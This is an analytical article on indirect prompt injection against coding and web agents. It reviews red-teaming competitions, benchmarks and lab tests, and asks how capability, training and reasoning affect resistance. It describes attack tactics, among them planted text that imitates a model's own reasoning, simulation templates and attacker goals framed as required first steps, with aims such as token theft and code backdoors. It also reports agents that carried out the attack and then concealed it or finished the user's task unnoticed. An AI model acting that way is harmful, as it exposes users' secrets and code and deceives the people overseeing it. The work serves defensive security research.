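Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attack attempts, roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attacks should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They did so in only 35%, so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios, although an uneven spread of attempts may explain part of the gap. An attacker who can choose the target would look for the more vulnerable scenarios, which the average rate doesn't show.

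Successful attacks also kept coming at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even a 0.5% success rate matters because an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. But that rate applies only to texts that someone wrote to hijack the agent, and the GitHub census found very few of those. The rate matters more for a project that faces repeated attacks, as Gemini CLI did.

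Because of the concealment condition, the success rates leave out some harmful acts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act, its reply passed the concealment check about 53% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Opus 4.5. Dividing each model's success rate by its pass rate on this check gives a rough estimate of how often it carried out the harmful act, whether or not it concealed it.

| Model | Attempts that met both conditions | Harmful acts where the reply also passed | Attempts that led to the harmful act |
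|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | about 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | about 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

The estimates are approximate because nine scenarios used only one of the checks, but Opus 4.5 apparently did what the attacker wanted about four times as often as its headline rate suggests. In most of those cases, its reply contained some sign of what it had done. If the agent has weakened a test, a warning in the reply lets Ines undo the change. If it has sent away her GitHub token, she can revoke the token, but the warning comes too late to prevent the theft.

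All 13 models are now out of date. By November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, and later tests on the benchmark built from this competition cover newer models. In October, Gray Swan opened a new contest in indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes. Developers have made their models substantially more robust since the company's first contest in 2024, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The old rates are therefore no guide to which agent to choose today, but they can still help explain what makes a model resistant.

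### What 13 models can show

Dziemian and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation between that score and the attack success rate was r = −0.31 (p = 0.3). More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if there were no relationship.

Thirteen models are too few to show whether capability makes a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong protective effect and a modest harmful one. A correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, and reliably detecting a true correlation of −0.31 would require about 80 models.

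Even 13 models provide less evidence than the number suggests, because they come from only nine developers and models from the same developer tend to behave alike. Three are Claude models, two are versions of GPT-5 and two are from Amazon's Nova family. Science questions are also a poor measure of the skills an agent needs to carry out an attack.

The models' settings also differed. Gray Swan turned off extended reasoning, or thinking, for all models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Thinking appeared to help Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways. The GPQA scores came from other sources, so some models may have been scored in a different mode from the one participants attacked.

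Comparing individual models is more informative than the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. Something other than science ability must account for that gap.

The order is clearer within the Claude family, where the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. But the estimates in the table suggest that much of this drop came from differences in how often the replies concealed harmful acts. From Haiku to Opus, the rate of harmful acts fell by only about a third, while the share of them that the reply concealed fell by almost half. Haiku also had thinking on, unlike the other two. Amazon's models fit the same pattern, with Nova 2 Lite more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier, but two small families are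 too few to establish a general rule.

### Why attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

After the competition, the organisers chose 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They ran each one once against every model, including two that had not taken part.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against the other models |
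|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (the original target) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on nearly all the other models. Strong models were rarely vulnerable to attacks that had beaten weak ones. Even on its original target, a successful attack did not always work again. For the Claude and GPT models, it succeeded in at least half of the reruns. Attacks on Opus 4.5 therefore worked on some other models about as consistently as attacks usually did on the model they were written for.

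An independent test of web agents found the same asymmetry. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but the choice of scenarios could also explain the result. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and they came from just a few scenarios. Those scenarios may be easier to attack because the harmful act looks more like part of the job, in which case other models would fail there too. Comparing attacks that broke different models in the same scenarios would show how much of the transfer is due to the attacks themselves. Participants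 could also rework an attack that had succeeded on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable.

Some attacks worked widely with only small changes in wording. One participant's template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The most effective tactic overall was to imitate the model's own reasoning, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion, but it succeeded in only 4.3% of attempts, not far above most other tactics.

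An attacker who doesn't know which model a project uses should therefore develop the attack against the most resistant one available. Each success takes more effort, but the attack is likely to work on other models too. A maintainer who switches to a more resistant model blocks many of the easy attacks, and those that remain would probably have worked on the old model as well.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the results similarly. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, stresses that resistance varied sharply between models and did not rise uniformly with capability.

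### INFUSE: following an attack and finishing it

The competition's success rates depend on both whether a model follows the injected instructions and whether it can complete the attacker's task, so a weak model may score well because it fails at the task. In *I-HITL* (2026), for instance, open-source Qwen and DeepSeek models often tried to take over an account for the attacker but couldn't complete all the steps. Khodayari and colleagues found that many models seemed to resist injections in raw web pages only because they produced no usable output.

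Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring each factor separately in *INFUSE*. They gave 19 models 40 software and system tasks in isolated containers, where the agent could issue one shell command per turn. They planted 56 prewritten attacks in places such as files, file names and program output. They did 26,220 runs without defences.

A language model read the transcript of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced what the agent did or decided to do, even if the attack then failed. Separately, a program looked for concrete traces of a completed attack, such as a changed password file. The judge found that 19.6% of attacks, averaged over the models, had influenced the agent, and the program found traces of 15.4%.

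| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Followed the attack, according to the judge | Left traces of a completed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
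| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |

Newer or more capable models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5 followed three times as many attacks as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a legitimate first step in the user's task, carried it out, and then finished the task. It completed 94.3% of its ordinary tasks while under attack, so a user who checked only the result would usually have been satisfied. GPT-5.4 was as good as GPT-5 at the ordinary tasks but followed less than half as many attacks.

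Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure in the judge's column, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the model resists attacks. Many of its runs stopped early because they hit a spending limit, so the agent may not have had time to follow the planted text. The program still found traces of an attack in 11.4% of the model's runs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo followed more than twice as many attacks as it left traces of, while for GPT-5 the two figures are almost equal. Across the 18 models with complete figures, the correlation between completing ordinary tasks and following attacks works out at only about 0.07, compared with about 0.46 between completing ordinary tasks and leaving traces of an attack. On these figures, better agents were no more likely to follow planted text, but they may have been more likely to finish the attacker's work.

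This evidence is only suggestive, because the second correlation narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance and falls to about 0.34 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both scores also contain errors. The program sometimes flagged ordinary work as an attack, which may be why GPT-5.4 has more traces than followed attacks. In a sample that people checked, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had complied.

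Nguyen and colleagues also compared capability directly with resistance, using scores on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The correlation was −0.28, close to the competition's −0.31 and just as uncertain. Their plot leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to follow more attacks, with a correlation of about 0.50, but the same model was at no greater risk in its longer runs. Like *Beyond the Payload*, the study therefore doesn't establish that persistence makes a model easier to hijack.

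The harness also affected whether attacks succeeded. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex with the same models and tasks, only 22% worked again. The rates in the table therefore describe these models in one very simple harness, against attacks that nobody adapted to them.

### Capability or training?

One explanation of these results is that greater capability makes a model more resistant. A stronger model may be better at working out whose interests an instruction serves, and at noticing that a request for a password doesn't belong on a documentation page. The ordering of the Claude models fits this explanation, and so does the improvement between generations. The competition's attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *I-HITL*, too, the more advanced GPT and Gemini models were generally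 more resistant than the less advanced ones.

Resistance may instead depend on how each developer trains its models. Newer models tend to be more capable, but their developers have also had more time to train them against prompt injection, so either could explain progress between generations. Of the two, only training can explain differences between equally capable models. In INFUSE, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed the same share of ordinary tasks, yet followed 12.6%, 26.3% and 41.9% of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues favour the training explanation for the same reason, although developers differ in many other ways, including data and model design.

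Experiments that keep the underlying model fixed give more direct evidence. SecAlign is a method for training a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, and Meta has released versions of its Llama models with this training. Nguyen and colleagues ran 400 pairings of attack and task on two Llama models, with and without SecAlign training.

| Model | Followed the attack without SecAlign | Followed the attack with SecAlign |
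|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

Training clearly helped. Size alone did not, but the larger model may have gained more from the training. If that holds more widely, the two explanations are partly compatible, because capability would help a model learn resistance, though it would still need training. However, the small difference between the two trained models could be due to chance, and the test used a fixed set of attacks. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model was also in Gray Swan's competition, as one of a group of open-weight models that generally did worse than Claude and GPT against human attackers.

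Training a model on more attacks doesn't guarantee that it will resist them better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two collections of successful attacks. New attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller one in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. The eight-task gap could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

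A cleaner test would take several models of differing capability from one developer and train one copy of each on the same attacks, leaving another copy untrained. Attackers who adapt to each model would then get the same number of attempts at every copy, with the same harness and thinking settings. If the untrained copies became more resistant as capability rose, that would support the first explanation. If only the trained copies resisted well, at every level of capability, that would support the second. The researchers would also need to record separately whether the agent started the attacker's task and whether it finished, because otherwise an agent that tried and failed could be counted as one that resisted. The Llama comparison has this basic design, but with only two models, from different releases, and no adaptive attackers.

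## Reasoning experiments: when longer thinking helps and when it hurts

The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate than the effect of capability or training. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and developers can turn this reasoning off or set its length. Researchers can then attack the same model at each setting and compare the results.

Ines can change this setting too. If she turns it up, her agent will probably fix more bugs, but it is harder to predict whether the agent will follow planted instructions more or less often.

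### A rule to reason with

Suppose issue 212 contains an instruction to upload a configuration file before running the tests. An agent that doesn't use thinking makes its next tool call immediately after reading it. Thinking lets the agent first work out that a stranger wrote the instruction, that fixing a date bug doesn't require an upload, and that the file contains Ines's token.

To use those observations, the model needs a rule about whose instructions count. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes one that ranks system messages first, user messages second and tool messages last. Under this rule, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction conflicts with them or is unrelated to them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

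"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For instructions consistent with higher-priority ones, it split up requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", placed the pieces at different priority levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted with higher-priority ones, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreak examples. The trained model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

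Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction in web pages and tool output as one to ignore. A coding agent can't do that, because it has to act on some of what an issue says. It also has more kinds of text to rank, including rule files. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and notes that earlier published methods had no more than three or four.

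Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, list four conditions for safe behaviour under attack. The model must separate its context into parts, a suitable rule must exist, the model must know it, and the model must apply it to cases unlike those in its training. They found that more reasoning helps with the last condition but make no claim about the other three. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion suggest that models often fail to meet the first.

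### How thinking could help the attacker

| What longer thinking might do | Who benefits | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule about whose instructions count | The user | Strong in simple tests, mixed in agents |
| Decode a disguised or complicated instruction that a weaker model would miss | The attacker | One indirect result, in arithmetic |
| Accept a plausible justification for the attacker's request | The attacker | Comparisons with thinking on and off, but not in coding agents |
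| Continue planted reasoning as if it were the model's own | The attacker | Several experiments, none of which shows that longer thinking makes it worse |
| Read more text by strangers over a longer task | The attacker | Correlations only |

The correlations in the last row come mainly from the INFUSE tests by Nguyen and colleagues. They concern longer tasks rather than longer thinking, which differ because an agent can think for a long time about a single file.

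### More thinking against obvious attacks

Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, provided the first strong evidence that reasoning helps. They tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied only how much computation the models used for thinking. They did no extra training against the attacks.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker could fill. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. Some attacks filled the block with worked examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model revised the attack up to 25 times in response to failures. More effort by the attacker raised the attack's success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort, the rate tended towards zero as the target model thought longer.

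Another test was closer to indirect prompt injection. The model received a question and a web page with the answer. The researchers had inserted instructions into the page telling the model to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough thinking, the attack success rate per attempt fell to zero in most settings.

The times-seven attack showed a different pattern when the model did little thinking. With very little thinking, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't do the extra multiplication. Its success rate rose with a little more thinking, then fell as thinking increased further. This is the indirect evidence that reasoning can help a model carry out a complicated instruction it would otherwise get wrong.

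Zaremba and colleagues also found that more thinking helped little when the rule was ambiguous, because the attacker could find a wording that didn't clearly break it. Some attacks got o1-mini to think less, which made it more vulnerable. In most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases. Long thinking may not have caused these failures, since a confusing attack could produce both.

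The web page test was easy for the defender because nobody who asks a factual question wants the answer "COMPROMISED", and the model could only reply. Planted text in an issue is harder to recognize as an attack when it resembles a step in the fix.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They set a reasoning budget. When a model reached it, they made the model answer at once, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

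In the main injection test, each prompt contained a task and data with an unrelated instruction inside it, and told the model not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning generally helped, as it had for OpenAI's models. But a budget of 100 tokens cuts a reasoning model off almost as soon as it starts, so part of the gain may come only from no longer cutting it off so early.

They then counted failures by checking whether the malicious content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, instead of checking the final answer, and the trend reversed.

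| Model | What counted as a failure | Resisted with a 100-token budget | Resisted with a long budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | The final answer followed the planted instruction | About 35% | About 75% (16,000 tokens) |
| R1-Qwen-14B | The reasoning contained the malicious content | About 90% | Below 20% (16,000 tokens) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | The reasoning contained an unsafe tool call | 100% | About 87% (8,000 tokens) |

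The reversal is largely a result of the counting method. A longer chain of reasoning has more tokens in which the forbidden text can appear, even if the model rejects it a sentence later, just as a longer series of attacks has more attempts that can succeed.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is less of a concern for prompt injection, where the attacker usually needs the model to act or answer in a certain way. But it matters a great deal if the attacker wants a secret and can read the reasoning. For example, an agent in a public build pipeline that prints its reasoning to the job log could leak a token there even if its final comment reveals nothing.

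The row for Phi-4-reasoning is more relevant to agents, because some models can call tools in the middle of their reasoning. Those calls take effect immediately, so hiding the reasoning from the attacker doesn't help. But the models in this test had no real tools. The researchers told them to write calls between special markers and counted the unsafe ones. With only 100 tokens, the models also had little room to write a call, which may explain part of the perfect score.

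### Planted thoughts

A model's reasoning is text in its context, and each new sentence builds on the ones before. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models problems in mathematics, science and coding, inserted an unhelpful passage at the start of their reasoning, and let them continue from there. Some passages rambled, some solved a different problem, and some contained mistakes.

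When asked whether such a passage was relevant, most models judged correctly, and larger ones did better. When the passage was already in a model's thinking, the model often continued from it and got the problem wrong. In all three model families tested, larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant passages. A sentence prompting the model to think again helped only a little with these passages.

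In another test, the passage inserted into the model's reasoning contained a harmful question and a jailbreak. The smallest model in each family gave the fewest harmful answers. When the researchers put the attack in the user's message instead, larger models in the R1-Distill family tended to give fewer harmful answers. So a larger model's advantage against ordinary attacks may not extend to attacks inside its reasoning.

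A stranger who writes a GitHub issue can't normally insert text into the model's reasoning. The closest available attack is to write an issue or document that reads like the model's own thinking and hope that the model continues it. Ye and colleagues had shown that imitation reasoning can work, and *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents with real tools in an isolated network.

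The user asked the agent to summarise a business document that contained planted text. In one task, the attacker wanted the agent to open a connection that could leak secrets from the machine. In the other, the attacker wanted it to copy a repository, add a backdoor to the code and upload the result. To write the planted text, the researchers openly asked a model to do these things and copied its reasoning. They ran each version 50 times and counted only completed attacks.

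| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, connection | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, connection | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The target model's own reasoning | 8% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| The same, between markers that normally enclose reasoning | 42% | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| The other model's reasoning, between markers | 20% | 14% | 0% | 2% |

A harness could strip out the markers, which would have stopped most of the successful attacks on MiniMax-M2.5. Users would have had little warning of the attacks. When the planted text combined the model's own reasoning with the markers, MiniMax-M2.5's final reply did not mention it in about 70% of runs, compared with 2% when the text gave ordinary instructions.

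The style may not fully explain the result. Illendula and colleagues point out that the copied reasoning also contained the model's plan for completing the attack, so the agent received a worked solution in familiar words. The experiment supports the idea that a model can mistake a stranger's text for its own reasoning, but it doesn't show that a higher effort setting makes the mistake more likely, because it didn't vary how long the agents thought.

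### The same agents with thinking on and off

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, made a cleaner comparison. They replayed banking, Slack, office and travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark up to the moment when an agent had just read planted text, then ran the rest of each task several times with thinking on and off. An attack counted as successful if the agent went on to make a harmful tool call for the attacker, even if it got some details wrong.

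| Model | Tasks | Attack success per run, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four areas | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Thinking protected the Qwen models but made Gemini and Nemotron much easier to hijack. Nemotron's low hijack rate without thinking may partly reflect trouble carrying out the attack. All the models started from tasks that Qwen3-8B had begun, and a small model might struggle to make a working tool call in the middle of another model's task without thinking. In that case, thinking would have improved Nemotron's ability to carry out injected instructions more than it increased its willingness to follow them, but a measure based on actual calls can't separate the two effects.

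Jia and colleagues also worked out when the agent's decision forms. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the agent complies from starting point $s$, and $\bar{y}$ the overall share of runs in which it complies. The share of the variation that reading the planted text has already settled is

$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Suppose an agent complies in half of all runs. If it always complies from half of the starting points and never from the others, $V$ is 1, and the thinking that follows does not change the outcome. If it complies half the time from every starting point, $V$ is 0.

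For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 without thinking and 0.62 with it, so thinking shifted part of the decision to after the agent had read the text, when either outcome was still possible. In the banking tasks, 66% of the variation was settled once the agent had read the text, 78% after it had written 30% of its reasoning, and 87% after 70%. The shift was largest when the planted text was disguised as a message from the user, which gave the agent two apparently legitimate requests to weigh. It was smaller when the text was worded as an override of earlier instructions.

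Agents that noticed the planted text did not always resist it. In the banking cases where the agent sometimes complied and sometimes resisted, it discussed the text early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it complied and in nearly half of those where it resisted. In one run, the agent reasoned that the user's request was unclear, without mentioning a password, and then changed the user's password as the attacker wanted.

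Thinking also makes test results noisier. Two runs of the same case agreed 90 to 99% of the time for most models without thinking, but only 65 to 94% with it. Two single runs, like those Zhu and colleagues used to illustrate how Codex handles malicious test files, can therefore differ by chance alone.

### Reasoning can reinforce misplaced trust

Where the planted text appears may help explain why thinking sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with thinking on and off in simulated food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. When the attacker had altered the agent's system prompt, thinking raised the attack success rate for every model in every area, by up to 42 percentage points. Thinking also usually raised the rate when the attacker had forged a message from one of the agent's own tools.

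The results were more mixed for text from the environment, such as product descriptions. Thinking reduced attack success for DeepSeek-V3.2 in two areas, by two and six percentage points, but raised it for Kimi K2 in all three, by two to ten points. In Gray Swan's competition, thinking had appeared to help Kimi K2. Each combination had only 50 tasks, so a two-point difference is a single task and the smaller differences mean little.

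Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies a model's existing trust. A model that already trusts its system prompt uses the extra thinking to justify obeying it, even when the prompt sends the user's money to the wrong account. They base this explanation on their reading of individual cases, but it fits how developers train models. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training in ranked roles gives more influence to any text the harness labels as privileged, even when the label is wrong. A coding agent that loads a stranger's rule file is in a similar position, and more thinking could make it follow the ranking of roles more faithfully, which would help the attacker.

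*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking adds more resistance when the attack resembles material from the model's training, so models that are already robust gain the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits this pattern in Risky-Bench. When the attacker had forged the agent's memories, thinking lowered the attack success rate against Haiku by eight points in each area but raised it against Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Nemotron fits only if its low rate without thinking came from incompetence.

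### Effort settings on GitHub tasks

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a coding agent's work. They trained a small language model to write injections and tried its attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra at three levels of reasoning effort. The GitHub tasks involved managing repositories, for example by inviting a collaborator, so they tested the use of a coding agent's tools more than programming.

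| Reasoning effort | GitHub tasks, per attempt | GitHub tasks, per scenario (ten attempts) | All tasks, per attempt | All tasks, per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.6% | 62.8% | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 29.2% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 31.4% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 43.6% |

On GitHub tasks, more thinking made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Across all tasks, which also included shopping and daily life, high effort reduced the success rate per attempt by about a tenth compared with low effort. The researchers had trained the attacker against Terra at medium effort on the GitHub tasks and didn't retrain it for the other settings, so an attacker trained against high effort might succeed more often at that setting.

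Thinking may have helped so little because of how the attacks were worded. An attacker model trained only against a weak target wrote commands that cancelled the user's request, a conflict that is easy to recognise. The model trained against Terra kept the user's request and presented the attacker's goal as a step that had to come first. An agent that checks whether such an instruction serves the user's task may conclude that it does.

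Other tests have found the same difference between crude and plausible attacks. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GPT-5 tended to ignore commands to override its task, and often asked for more details instead of acting. The paper also describes a separate class of attack, in which the instruction looks like something the document should contain, such as payment details in a bill. An attacker can therefore deliberately create the ambiguity that limited OpenAI's early results.

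### Steering by online shops

The largest recent gain from reasoning comes from a test without prompt injection. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) sent agents to simulated online shops that favoured certain products through sponsored listings, hidden costs and similar commercial methods. Each request had exactly one best product, and *CAVEAT* measured how often the agent bought it.

With the steering on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. The older GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3%. These results suggest that extra thinking can help a model stick to its user's goal when its environment steers it towards something else. This should also help against planted text, but a shop that promotes a worse laptop isn't pretending that the user asked for it, as planted text might.

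Even high effort failed when the shop was large enough. In a harder set of tasks with 2,112 products each, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of runs without steering and in none of the 50 runs with it. In all 50, the agent stopped at the first of 88 pages of results. It couldn't reason about products it hadn't seen, just as Claude Code couldn't reason about the DNS text in 0DIN's trap.

Li and colleagues then changed the harness so that the agent had to establish the user's goal before browsing and check its choice before buying. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hard set rose from zero to 80%, an improvement that a high effort setting alone had not produced.

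*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) applies a similar idea to defence, steering the model's thinking so that it lists the instructions it intends to follow. The system then traces the source of each instruction and neutralises any that came from untrusted text. Steering the start of the thinking cut attack success to about 30%, a check at the end cut it below 20%, and the two together worked best. The method depends on the model listing every instruction it will act on, and the agent that changed the password might not have done so.

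## Laboratory tests of 2026: adaptive attackers, stronger models and fallback models

Anthropic tests its major Claude models for prompt injection before release. In 2026 it ran the same attackers against models of different capability, some of them with thinking both on and off. The most detailed results for coding agents are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. Attacks on this model succeeded in 0.1% of attempts in one test and 57% in another. Most of that gap comes from the attacker, but part of it is because an older model answered many of the requests meant for Fable 5.1.

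Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. The tests also covered its predecessor Fable 5, the somewhat less capable Opus 5, and the smaller Sonnet 5.

### A fixed set of attacks

The first test covered 37 scenarios and used 1,804 attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's public competitions. Gray Swan removed duplicates, kept attacks that had worked on many models, and ran them without Anthropic's special defences against prompt injection.

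| Model | Breached within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 resisted attacks best. It was weakest at operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, had an overall rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

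Every score in the table comes from attacks that were not written for the model being tested. Anthropic explains that models which took part in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because many of the attacks were tailored to them, so it reports only models that did not take part. This makes the comparison between models fairer. But Ines could reasonably conclude from these scores that prompt injection was nearly solved for her coding agent, and so underestimate the risk from attacks tailored to it.

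Nobody revises a fixed attack after it fails. Once attacks are known, developers can also train their models on similar ones, so a falling attack success rate may show only that the models have learned to recognise older attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods that learn from each defence's responses. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against these adaptive attacks. Real attackers can adapt in the same way, because they can study a defence after the defender has committed to it.

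In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding test without extra safeguards. By September, a stronger attacker was breaching newer Claude models in nearly every coding scenario. The tests were different, so this doesn't mean that the models got worse, but the February result was little evidence of how Opus 4.6 would do against a better attacker.

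### An attacker trained on the test

Gray Swan's tool for this kind of testing, Shade, combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) and ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it without further training against the newer models on the same 40. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 for each model and setting.

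There were two versions. Gray Swan trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic plans to use it as its main coding test. All figures here are for models without injection detectors, which are described later.

| Model | Thinking | Older attacker, per attempt | Older attacker, scenarios breached | Stronger attacker, per attempt | Stronger attacker, scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
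| Fable 5.1 | On | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | On | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 84.94% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

As in the competition, counting successes by scenario gives a different result from counting them by attempt. The older attacker's attempts succeeded less than a third as often against Opus 5 as against Fable 5.1, but it breached almost as many scenarios, 27 for Opus 5 and 31 for Fable 5.1.

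The choice of attacker also matters more than the choice of model. Opus 5 looked fairly robust against one attacker, with an attack success rate of 2.68%, but the rate rose to 90.93% when Gray Swan switched attackers and kept the scenarios and number of attempts the same.

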